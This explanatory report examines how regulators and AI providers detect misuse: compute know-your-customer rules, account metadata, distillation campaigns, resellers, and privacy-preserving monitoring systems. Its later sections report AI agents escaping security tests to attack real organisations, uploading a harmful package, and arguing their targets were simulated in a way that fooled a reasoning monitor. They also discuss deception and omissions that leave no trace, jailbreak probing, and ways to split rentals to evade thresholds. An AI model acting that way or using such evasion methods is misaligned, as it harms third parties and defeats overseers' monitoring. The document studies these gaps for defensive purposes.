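The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions. In 2017, they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. These figures suggest that fewer than two alerts in 1,000 led to follow-up by law enforcement. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that European authorities investigated only about 10% of suspicious-transaction reports further, a share that had hardly changed since 2006.

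The results look worse when measured by money recovered. Europol estimated in 2016 that authorities in the EU permanently confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits.

None of these figures fairly measures the whole system. The Bank Policy Institute has an interest in lighter rules. A report that nobody follows up at the time may help years later, when an investigator searches for a name. In a 2020 study by the US Government Accountability Office, the auditor for Congress, more than 72% of staff surveyed at six federal law-enforcement agencies said they had used banks' reports in investigations. Confiscation figures also leave out criminals whom the checks deterred. Those criminals are hard to count, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

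Compute KYC would probably work better than the comparison with banking suggests, at least for large customers. A bank has to spot suspicious transfers among millions of ordinary ones, often without a clear definition of what is suspicious, while a cloud provider applying the November rule has to answer a factual question about relatively few customers. The provider can also afford thorough checks. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 760 H100s would bring in about $13 million a year, enough to justify paying investigators to visit a customer's office and trace the company's owners.

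Smaller customers resemble bank customers much more than large ones do. If governments extended know-your-customer (KYC) rules to everyone who rents a single GPU, providers would have to check a huge number of students, start-ups and hobbyists, and most of the people flagged by any warning sign would be innocent. Model providers face the same problem in detecting fraudulent accounts, which cost far less to open than a cluster does to rent.

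Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) reported that on the day the chip rule took effect, the American agency FinCEN proposed letting banks decide according to risk whether to verify a new account's beneficial owners, instead of verifying them by default. The chip rule, which came from another department, asks data centres to look harder for hidden owners. A data centre that relies on a customer's bank to identify those owners could find that the bank has stopped checking.

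### Splitting the work between providers

Bank customers who want to avoid a report on cash deposits over $10,000 sometimes make several smaller deposits. This is called structuring, and it's a crime in the United States even if the money is clean. Customers can do the same with computing power. Suppose one company rents H100s from three unconnected providers:

| Provider | H100s rented | TPP |
|---|---|---|
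| A | 400 | 6.3 million |
| B | 300 | 4.7 million |
| C | 200 | 3.2 million |
| Total | 900 | 14.2 million |

None of the three providers sees anything near 12 million. If the 12-million limit applied to the customer's total, only someone with all three providers' figures could see that the customer had exceeded it.

Seferis and Fist (2025) argue that pooling providers' reports can reveal when one owner splits its rentals across several providers. Each provider would tell a central body who ultimately owns each customer and how much computing that customer rented. The central body would then add up the amounts for each owner, without needing any customer's code or data.

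This works only if providers also report customers below the limit. If the limit is T and providers report every customer above a lower floor f, an evader who wants to exceed the limit and stay out of the database needs more than T/f accounts. With a limit of 760 H100s and a floor of 76, that means more than ten accounts, each with its own contract. A floor of eight chips would require more than 95 accounts, but it would also put many university laboratories in the database.

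The reports also have to identify the owner correctly. If the customer rents from A, B and C through three shell companies with different nominees, the pool shows three small, unrelated customers. The central body could look for shared payment accounts, log-in addresses or contact details, or for rentals that always start and stop together. Each of these checks would require collecting more data about innocent customers, and a careful evader could avoid most of them.

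Pooled reports also need a common unit. Heim and colleagues found that providers bill some rentals by the second and others by the month, and none of the major providers publishes exactly how it allocates and measures usage. The figures would be easy to add once a regulator had defined the unit, for example as the most chips rented at once or the total chip-hours.

Even a correct total of a customer's computing use across providers doesn't show that the customer did anything wrong. Many companies use several clouds so that a failure at one doesn't stop their business, or because no single provider has enough chips available. The total is also only an upper limit on the size of any single job.

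The November rule only partly addresses splitting rentals across sites. It adds up the computing at "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with three connected sites in Malaysia can't avoid the rule by renting out 400 H100s at each. But three separately owned, unconnected sites may each count separately, even if one Chinese company rents from all of them.

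This matters less for very large training runs. To complete 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, with the chips running at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, a developer would need about 32,500 H100s, spread across 43 data centres that are each just below the threshold. The data centres would also have to exchange data constantly during training, which would be slow over long distances. Exchanging data might also make them "linked", though it's unclear how the rule treats a connection that the customer sets up without telling the operators.

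Running a finished model is much easier to split across sites. Each data centre can hold its own copy and answer its own users without exchanging anything with the others. A company could serve a very large number of people from dozens of unconnected sites, each with fewer than 760 H100s. BIS says it wants to restrict computing power for running advanced models as well as training them, but the per-site threshold leaves a large gap in the restrictions on running them.

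### Objections from industry and privacy groups

Cloud companies object that they will lose customers because of the checks. Udinmwen's article quotes one response to NVIDIA's revenue condition, which was that it "will definitely hurt business". The standard reply is that a high threshold limits the damage to a few customers, as Egan and Heim intended. That helps a provider with thousands of small clients, but does little for a data centre in Malaysia that depends on two or three large Chinese clients.

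The rule also leaves companies unsure how far back their liability goes. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". The firm suggests that multi-site operators consider whether to separate the computing that serves customers from the listed places and the computing that serves everyone else. That might keep some sites outside the aggregate, and it would make the remaining rentals easier to count.

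The provider is arguably the wrong party to judge who owns a customer. It has a commercial reason to accept a plausible answer, and it usually lacks access to tax records, intelligence or foreign registers. A government could take over the difficult cases and tell the provider only whether a customer was acceptable. The provider would then have to trust a decision it couldn't check, and a customer rejected by mistake would need a way to appeal.

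Privacy groups' objections to the 2024 proposal apply less strongly to a rule about companies that rent hundreds of chips, but many of those objections would apply again if the reports were pooled in one database. The database would show which companies were building up computing power and when, information that would interest competitors and foreign spies as well as regulators. A leak would do less harm if reports contained only an owner's identifier and a monthly total, rather than passports and log-in histories. But less detailed reports would also make it harder to discover that two shell companies had the same owner.

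Ownership checks can also expand to cover other matters. According to Bureaucracy Times, the FinCEN proposal to relax banks' duties would also let them ask beneficial owners about their immigration status and permission to work when other signs of risk justified it. Giving cloud providers a similar power would do little to establish who controlled a large cluster, but it could deter foreign researchers from renting one.

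## What account records and usage patterns reveal about misuse and misbehaviour

Most people who misuse AI do it through an ordinary account with a model provider, not on a rented cluster. Even under zero data retention, the provider knows who signed up, how they paid and how they used the service. These records can be good evidence that one operator controls many accounts, but much weaker evidence of what the operator wants.

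### The records that remain without the text

A provider needs most of these records to send bills and keep its service running.

| Record | What it can suggest | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Name, email, phone number and sign-up date | Someone opened a batch of accounts together | Students joining a course |
| Payment method and billing address | Several accounts have one payer | A company paying for its staff |
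| IP addresses and device details | Several accounts run from one place | An office or university network |
| Request times and the model called | Automation, or accounts taking turns | A scheduled business process |
| Token counts | Unusually heavy use | A firm that produces long reports |
| Number and type of tool calls | An agent running many commands | A software developer at work |
| Errors and refusals | Someone probing the model's limits | A security team studying an attack |

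If the customer reaches the model through a cloud company, that company may hold the sign-up and payment details while the model provider has only some of the usage records.

Refusals can mislead anyone looking for misuse, even though they seem like the most direct sign of it. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that when its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands. The staff would therefore have looked like attackers in a log of refusals.

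### How shared traits link accounts

An analyst can look for accounts with a common operator by linking any two that share a trait, such as a payment card. Accounts connected by a chain of links form a cluster. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a phone number with C, all three are in the same cluster, even if A and C share no traits.

Chance links between unrelated accounts can ruin this method. A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs. If unrelated accounts share a trait in one pair per million, the analyst gets about 500,000 false links. Each link joins two accounts, so the average account has one false link. If the links are random, unrelated accounts begin to merge into one giant cluster at about that average. At an average of two, the cluster would contain about 80% of all accounts.

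Requiring two matching traits greatly reduces false links if the traits are independent. If each trait matched by chance in one pair per million, the analyst would expect less than one false link among all 500 billion pairs. But traits are often correlated. Students at one university, for example, share a network and are all active the night before an exam. Analysts therefore learn more from a rare match, such as the same card number, than from a common one, such as the address of a popular relay service.

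Timing can link accounts that share no personal details. An operator with 100 accounts may spread requests evenly among them to stay below each account's limit, so the accounts speed up and slow down together. Timing also links a new account to the group if it takes over a banned account's share of the work within minutes of the ban.

A well-supported cluster of accounts is evidence of common control, or at least a common supplier, but not of wrongdoing. A company with 300 staff accounts paid for with one corporate card would also form a cluster.

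### The distillation campaigns of February 2026

The best-documented use of these methods is to detect distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling its Claude models and doesn't sell access to them in China. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

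The announcement combines two kinds of evidence. The third column below lists what the company could learn from account and request records, and the fourth lists findings based mainly on what users asked for in their prompts.

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence of coordination and origin | Evidence of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing; request metadata led to specific researchers | Prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning, graded answers and safe rewordings of politically sensitive questions |
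| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds of accounts of several types; metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff | Prompts on coding, data analysis and computer-using agents, and later attempts to reconstruct Claude's reasoning |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata and infrastructure; timing matched its public product plans | Prompts on coding by agents and the use of tools |

Records alone could also have provided some evidence of purpose. For example, a log of tool calls would show that an account used tools heavily. Records showed that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the accounts moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Many ordinary customers try a new model on the first day, but thousands of apparently unrelated accounts would not normally switch together.

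Individual accounts could look unremarkable. The campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account. Over a month, that would be 22 a day, which a busy programmer might easily exceed. Moonshot's average was higher, at more than 3,400 exchanges per account if "hundreds" of accounts means fewer than 1,000.

The prompts could look harmless too. Anthropic's example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. It was significant because variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. The company could still have found a large group of accounts under common control, whose operator had a strong interest in its newest model, without seeing any prompts. But that description would also fit a reseller, or a start-up dodging the limits on free accounts.

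### What outsiders could check

An ordinary reader can't test the attribution, because the announcement contains no IP addresses, account identifiers or logs. It also doesn't define "request metadata", and the strength of the evidence depends on what that metadata included. A connection from a lab's own network would be strong evidence against the lab, while an account name that matches an employee's could be a coincidence or an impersonation.

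Other companies are better able to verify misuse. Anthropic shares technical indicators with AI labs, cloud providers and authorities, who can search their own records for the same addresses or payment details. It reports that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their platforms, though it doesn't name the partners.

In September 2026, the National Security Agency issued an advisory as US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The same month, Anthropic raised the number of labs it accused to seven. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes one operation, attributed to Alibaba, with 151 million exchanges, about nine times the February total. Ruberry's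 *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI then accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

OpenAI's accusation is useful corroboration if it is based on OpenAI's own records. The government's accusation may be less independent, because Anthropic shares some of its evidence with the authorities.

In July 2026, American officials claimed that Moonshot had built its new model, Kimi K3, by distilling American ones. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled from US models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence for the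 claims about Kimi K3.

Account records can't settle the step that the researchers dispute. A provider can count the answers it sent, but it can't see what the recipient did with them. Even if every account in a cluster belonged to Moonshot, the records wouldn't show how much of Kimi K3's ability came from Claude and how much from Moonshot's own work. To establish that, an investigator would need access to Moonshot's training data, or at least careful comparisons of the models.

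### Resold access hides the real user

Anthropic attributes much of the February traffic to proxy services, which buy or steal access to AI models and resell it. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

Attackers use resellers too. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. It attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. (An API is the programming interface through which software sends requests to a model.)

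Resellers get access in several ways, each of which leaves a different misleading record. Willison (2026) describes an investigation by Matt Lenhard that found resellers exploiting free trials, paying with stolen credit cards, and sending requests through companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots. When a reseller uses a stolen card, the payment record shows the victim's name, and requests sent through a support chatbot appear to come from a legitimate business's customers, though they cover an unusual range of subjects.

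Some sellers don't sign up for accounts at all. *Inside the underground market for AI access*, by the login software company Okta, describes criminals openly selling stolen session tokens, which let a buyer use an account that somebody else has already logged in to. Identity checks at sign-up can't prevent this, because the account belongs to the person who passed them. The provider might still notice a login from a new country or a sudden jump in use.

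Pooling accounts also breaks up each buyer's history. Suppose a proxy with 20,000 accounts assigns every request to one of them at random. A buyer who sends 1,000 requests would use about 975 different accounts, nearly all of them only once. A provider looking for a pattern in one account's behaviour would find a mixture of requests from unrelated buyers. It might identify the pool as a reseller's, but it couldn't tell which requests came from the same buyer.

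Many people who use Claude through resellers are probably harmless. Resellers in China offer it for as little as 10% of the official price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*. They appeal to anyone who wants a bargain or lives where the service isn't available. *New March 2026 Paper Exposes Fraudulent Third‑Party APIs for Large Language Models* (DeepHub IMBA, 2026) summarises a study that found 17 such services mentioned in 187 academic publications. A provider's terms may justify banning a reseller's accounts, but the provider would be wrong to treat all the reseller's customers as suspected hackers.

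Some resellers secretly substitute a different model, so a customer's receipt for Claude doesn't prove that Claude wrote the answers.

The reseller can see each customer's prompts, and Tom's Hardware reports that some resellers collect prompts and outputs to sell as training data. According to ClawBeat, buying users' transcripts from resellers was one of the methods Anthropic found in its September investigation. A lab that does this can obtain Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests, so the provider's records would show only the original users, who may have been doing ordinary work.

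### Where the first alarm came from

Providers don't always discover misuse in their own records. Okta researchers found one resale service, Poison Claude, through its advertisements on criminal forums and messaging platforms, according to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026). They explained that the service relied on free credits for new cloud customers, such as a $100 bonus from Amazon. In the sign-up records, its accounts might have looked like new customers trying the product.

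The victims' own systems are the obvious place to look for evidence of the attacks that the NCSC described. The hacking software is currently "noisy" and so easy to detect, though the agency warns that future versions may be quieter. An attacker who runs an open model on rented or private machines creates no account with a model provider, so the victim's logs may be the only evidence available to outsiders.

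A third case left its clearest traces with the model provider. According to ISACA's *AI-Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups*, a Chinese-backed group used Claude to carry out 80–90% of each hacking operation, and people stepped in at only four to six decision points per intrusion. Public accounts are less clear about which record first raised suspicion. Request times and tool calls should show long stretches of rapid automated activity with occasional human input, but a programmer who leaves a coding agent running overnight produces much the same pattern.

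### Who noticed when agents left their tests

People were directing the AI in these cases, but in a series of incidents that came to light in 2026, AI agents left test environments and entered other organisations' systems without anyone telling them to attack those organisations. The companies running the tests had far more data than a typical outsider, yet several of the useful warnings came from ordinary security records.

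The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report describe a series of warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not understand its significance |
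| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after an internal service failed | Staff found evidence of a break-in, added protections and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion that its own security monitoring had detected | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
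| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual requests involving login credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and investigated |

The June and July alerts came from records of network activity, a service failure and credential use, none of which contain model reasoning. All three alerts were genuine, but staff treated the first two as narrower incidents than they were.

Neither company could identify the source from its own logs alone. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events and could tell that autonomous agents were responsible, but said in its first disclosure that it didn't know which model they used. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the intrusion. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and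 the same outside account during its own investigation. These matches connected the two cases.

Investigators with detailed logs can still identify the wrong party. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face later corrected its account of which outside organisations had been involved.

OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring already knowing what had happened.

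The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its past test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed, and Anthropic had yet to reach the third. In one incident, Claude also uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it.

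That search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August while preparing transcripts for outside investigators. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and no others as serious.

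Only about one in 1.3 million flagged transcripts contained a serious incident. An overseer with only network logs might manage something like the first stage, but would then have millions of possible cases and no text to sort them by.

*More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI disclosed further escapes in August. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer.

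### Which misbehaviour leaves a trace

Agents leave traces when they act on outside systems. An unexpected connection is the strongest sign of misbehaviour in a sealed test environment, where innocent internet traffic should be close to zero and even one connection deserves investigation. Anthropic acknowledges that it or its testing partner could have reviewed the network logs more thoroughly. A connection is a much weaker sign for an office assistant that visits hundreds of websites a day as part of its job, and the traffic patterns discussed earlier do little to distinguish its legitimate activity from misuse.

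Records of credential use can reveal when an agent logs in with a password nobody gave it. This works only if each agent has its own credentials. OpenAI, for example, had issued the same login to many of its test workloads, and the agents first used that login to leave one another messages. A log would have shown a permitted login to a permitted service, but not which agent was responsible.

Spending also leaves records, but the company responsible for the agent doesn't always hold them. A cloud host can see an agent start 50 extra machines, and a card company can see it try to make a payment. In the PyPI incident, Claude tried to find money for a phone number and failed. Any record of such an attempt might be held by a payment company that did not know an AI was involved.

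Deception may leave no outward trace. If an agent falsely tells its user that it has backed up a folder, the answer may be as long as a true one and take as long to write. The log of tool calls would show that no backup took place, but an overseer would also have to know what the agent had claimed. Omissions are even harder to detect. An agent that leaves a serious risk out of a summary makes no unusual connection and spends no extra money, and its answer is only a little shorter. *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (Moon, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found deceptive and harmful behaviour when it tested the two companies' models, but the institute was running the tests itself and didn't have to rely on restricted telemetry.

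Even complete transcripts may not show whether a model was being honest. In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation, as Claude had written in its reasoning. After further experiments, Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too strong. When researchers replayed parts of the run from the PyPI incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real, Claude mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

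Anthropic tested new software that reviews a model's reasoning after the fact. The software missed the PyPI incident because it accepted the same written reasoning, in which Claude argued that the environment was simulated. An alarm triggered by any internet connection from the test machine would not have depended on that argument.

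## Detecting misuse without keeping the prompts

Account records rarely show what a customer is trying to do, so model providers also run software that scans prompts and outputs for signs of misuse. Many business customers, especially in regulated industries, don't want a provider to keep that text. Zero data retention (ZDR) used to suit both sides, because the software could check each request and then discard it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI concluded that checking requests one at a time misses some of the most serious misuse. Each has since built a system that examines many requests together without letting its staff read them.

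### What zero data retention leaves out

ZDR has always had exceptions. Even under its older ZDR arrangement, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. It may also keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Some features fall outside the arrangement because they have to store data. Batch jobs, for example, stay on Anthropic's servers for 29 days.

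OpenAI also has exceptions to zero data retention (ZDR). The law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so even when a customer has ZDR, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as such, and people review them.

### Why providers want to look across requests

One of Anthropic's examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of working, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will work.

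OpenAI's example is harder to spot. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation on its own could come from an ordinary security worker.

Real attacks can also span many sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

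These cases require different amounts of data. A provider that kept only its classifier results might catch best-of-N jailbreaking, because it could see one account triggering the same filter hundreds of times in an hour. The two conversations about the company's software might not trigger a filter. To connect them, the provider has to know what both were about, which means keeping the text or something derived from it. Keeping only embeddings would protect prompts less well than deleting the text, since anyone who knows the encoder can often recover a short prompt from its embedding.

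### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic acted first. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that, since 9 June 2026, it has required prompts and outputs to be retained for 30 days for its Mythos-class models. These include Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 but adds safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), since Anthropic was already keeping conversations from its consumer plans.

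Under the rule, automated systems analyse the stored conversations together. Anthropic's staff can't read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open content in some circumstances, such as when the software flags it. A tamper-proof log records every access. After 30 days the system deletes the data, except for flagged material and anything the law requires Anthropic to keep. For customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's agent platform, the retained data stays with the cloud company.

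Anthropic expected complaints. Channel Insider quotes an Anthropic risk report that called the change "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer ZDR for its frontier models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing (PSP), which early customers were already testing. OpenAI planned to start rolling it out in September, and its terms now list it as an option. With ZDR, it works as follows:

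1. The customer's prompts and the model's answers stay on infrastructure that the customer controls.
2. Automated systems examine related interactions for patterns, such as repeated probing of the safeguards, coordination between accounts, or an agent that carries on after someone tells it to stop.
3. If they find one, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert, while the customer receives the full alert.
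4. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to take action against the customer. Its staff can't open the content.
5. The customer investigates using its own records. If it wants to appeal, it can choose to share relevant content with OpenAI.

OpenAI's announcement is clear about where the text is stored, but not about whose machines analyse it.

The current terms also let OpenAI withdraw ZDR from a customer for particular models after giving written notice. It then keeps the customer's content under one of two arrangements. Under Private Retention, the content is stored encrypted on OpenAI's infrastructure, and no one reviews it unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI's staff may read conversations that its classifiers have flagged, but only when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

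Private Retention covers flagged content and "a sample of requests", and sampling could make patterns across requests harder to find. The terms don't give the sampling rate. If OpenAI kept a random 10% of unflagged requests, and an attack consisted of five requests that each looked harmless, the chance that the sample would include at least two of them would be about 8%.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

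Anthropic announced its own alternative on 1 September, in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ordinary ZDR. The system, known as EFS, had entered public beta by 24 November, when Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported on it. In its full form, it works like this:

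1. Prompts and outputs go to storage in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's key. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.
2. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic. They look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, for stolen credentials, and for agents that exceed their users' intentions.
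3. When the systems find a possible threat, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team retrieves it from storage or through a programming interface.
4. The customer's own staff investigate, using the conversations in their storage.

Anthropic normally runs the analysis. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud company runs it and the data never leaves that company's environment.

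Customers can choose their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review separately, so using EFS doesn't guarantee all three. Customers who choose all three can't submit new batch jobs or use Anthropic's hosted agents, because both need stored data.

Anthropic's general retention page still allows the company to keep flagged sessions for up to two years under any arrangement, with no exception for EFS. It's unclear how this fits with the promise that Anthropic keeps no copy.

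Under EFS, the customer still has a copy, so "zero retention" describes only what the provider keeps. When reports of the plan first appeared, *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) objected that companies would still have to retain 30 days of prompts and outputs, so the change would not restore zero retention.

### How the three systems compare

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing with ZDR | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, full form |
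|---|---|---|---|
| What the software analyses | Up to 30 days of prompts and outputs | Related interactions | A rolling window of prompts and outputs |
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer | The customer |
| What an alarm reveals | Flagged content, to approved reviewers | Category and severity, to OpenAI; the full alert, to the customer | A case file without prompts or responses, to the customer |
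| Who investigates | Anthropic | The customer | The customer |
| Who can act against the account | Anthropic | OpenAI | Not stated in the announcement |
| Published error rates | None | None in the announcement or terms | None in the announcement or documentation |

PSP and EFS differ most when the customer itself is the suspect. Under PSP, OpenAI learns that something is wrong and can cut the customer off, though it has to decide from a category and a severity level. Under EFS, the flag goes to the customer. That works well if a criminal has stolen an employee's login or an agent is out of control, because the company wants to know. But if the company's managers are behind the misuse, the flag goes to the people responsible for it. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention its own staff receiving a copy of the flag, or any consequence for a customer that ignores one.

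Anthropic reduces this risk by limiting EFS to eligible organisations. It developed EFS with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. The fraudulent accounts in the distillation campaigns would have had trouble qualifying. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers using Mythos-class models. In effect, Anthropic reads less from customers whose identity it trusts more, so the protection depends on how well it verifies identity.

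Storing each customer's data separately may also make some attacks harder to detect. If a criminal used stolen logins from five companies, the evidence would be split across five separate stores. Anthropic describes the need to correlate activity across accounts, but doesn't say whether EFS can do this across customers.

### What the alarms are worth

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports recall, precision or a false-positive rate for its system in its announcement or data-retention documents. Customers are therefore agreeing to investigate alarms without knowing how many will be false, and outsiders can't tell how much misuse the systems miss.

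Even a low false-positive rate could create a lot of work. Suppose a company has 10,000 users, the system assesses each user's recent traffic once a day, and the false-positive rate is 0.1%. The company would get ten false alarms a day, and reviewing them at half an hour each would take five hours of staff time. If the company had one real case a year and the system caught it, that case would be one alarm among about 3,650.

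EFS leaves this work to the customer. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* puts it, "the alert queue is now yours to staff". The customer is at least well placed to do it, because it can read the conversations and ask the employee what they were doing.

OpenAI has a harder job under PSP. If it had 1,000 customers like this one, it would receive 10,000 false alerts a day, each with only a category and a severity. It could ask customers to share the conversations behind the most severe alerts, but a refusal would prove little, because a guilty customer would refuse and so might a law firm whose conversations are legally privileged.

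### Software still reads the text

PSP and EFS both use the approach described earlier of checking at the source and passing on only the result. Their software reads the prompts and outputs, and only the information that people at the provider receive is restricted. They therefore don't prove that an overseer can detect misuse from restricted telemetry.

If OpenAI announced that PSP had caught 95% of staged attacks, that would show how well software can detect them with full access to the conversations. It would not show what an internet provider could detect from packet sizes or a cloud host from power readings, because neither has the text needed to produce the signal.

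The history of these systems is evidence against relying on metadata. Under ordinary ZDR, both providers already had account records and could read each request as it arrived, and Anthropic also kept its classifier results. Both still decided they needed to compare the content of many requests. Anthropic expected the change to annoy its customers, which makes it more credible that the company saw a real gap. But neither company has published a count of attacks that it missed under ZDR and would have caught with the new system, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap was.

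### Summaries of how a whole population uses AI

Another way to learn from conversations without exposing them is to publish only summaries of many people's use. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that Anthropic built to do this. A language model briefly summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The system uses embeddings to group similar summaries, and a model describes each group. The system also drops groups that involve too few people and checks the descriptions for private information. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy on artificial conversations whose topics the researchers knew.

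Clio also revealed a set of accounts that were working together to generate search engine spam, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. To act on such a finding, a provider has to trace the group of conversations back to the accounts, and a published summary leaves out that link. A lone person planning a serious attack would probably not appear in the summary, because their conversations would form too small a group to be included.

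Clio's privacy depends on the model following its instructions and on later checks catching any mistakes. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a version with a formal privacy guarantee. This version applies differential privacy when grouping conversations and picking keywords for each group. A language model then writes each group's summary from the keywords.

The guarantee also limits what an overseer can learn about an individual. In its strictest form, changing one person's conversations can change the probability of any given report by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number the system's designers choose. Now suppose an overseer uses the report to decide whether that person is misusing AI. Whatever method the overseer uses:

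recall ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

With ε = 1, a differentially private method can be at most 2.7 times as likely to flag a guilty person as an innocent one. If one person in 10,000 is misusing AI, at most about one in 3,700 flags would be correct. A report that revealed who was misusing AI would therefore break its privacy guarantee. A guarantee that protects each conversation separately gives weaker protection to someone with many conversations, but the same principle applies.

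Such reports are much better at showing trends across a population. A regulator could use them to check whether people were asking for more medical advice than a year ago, or whether a new kind of fraud had become common. As with PSP and EFS, though, software has to read the conversations first.

### Two million bait prompts

Customers and regulators mostly have to take a provider's word about what it does with prompts. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that the security company Dragos tested some of these promises by putting bait into about two million prompts. It found that three providers had been breached, prompts had been stolen and zero data retention (ZDR) settings had been ignored.

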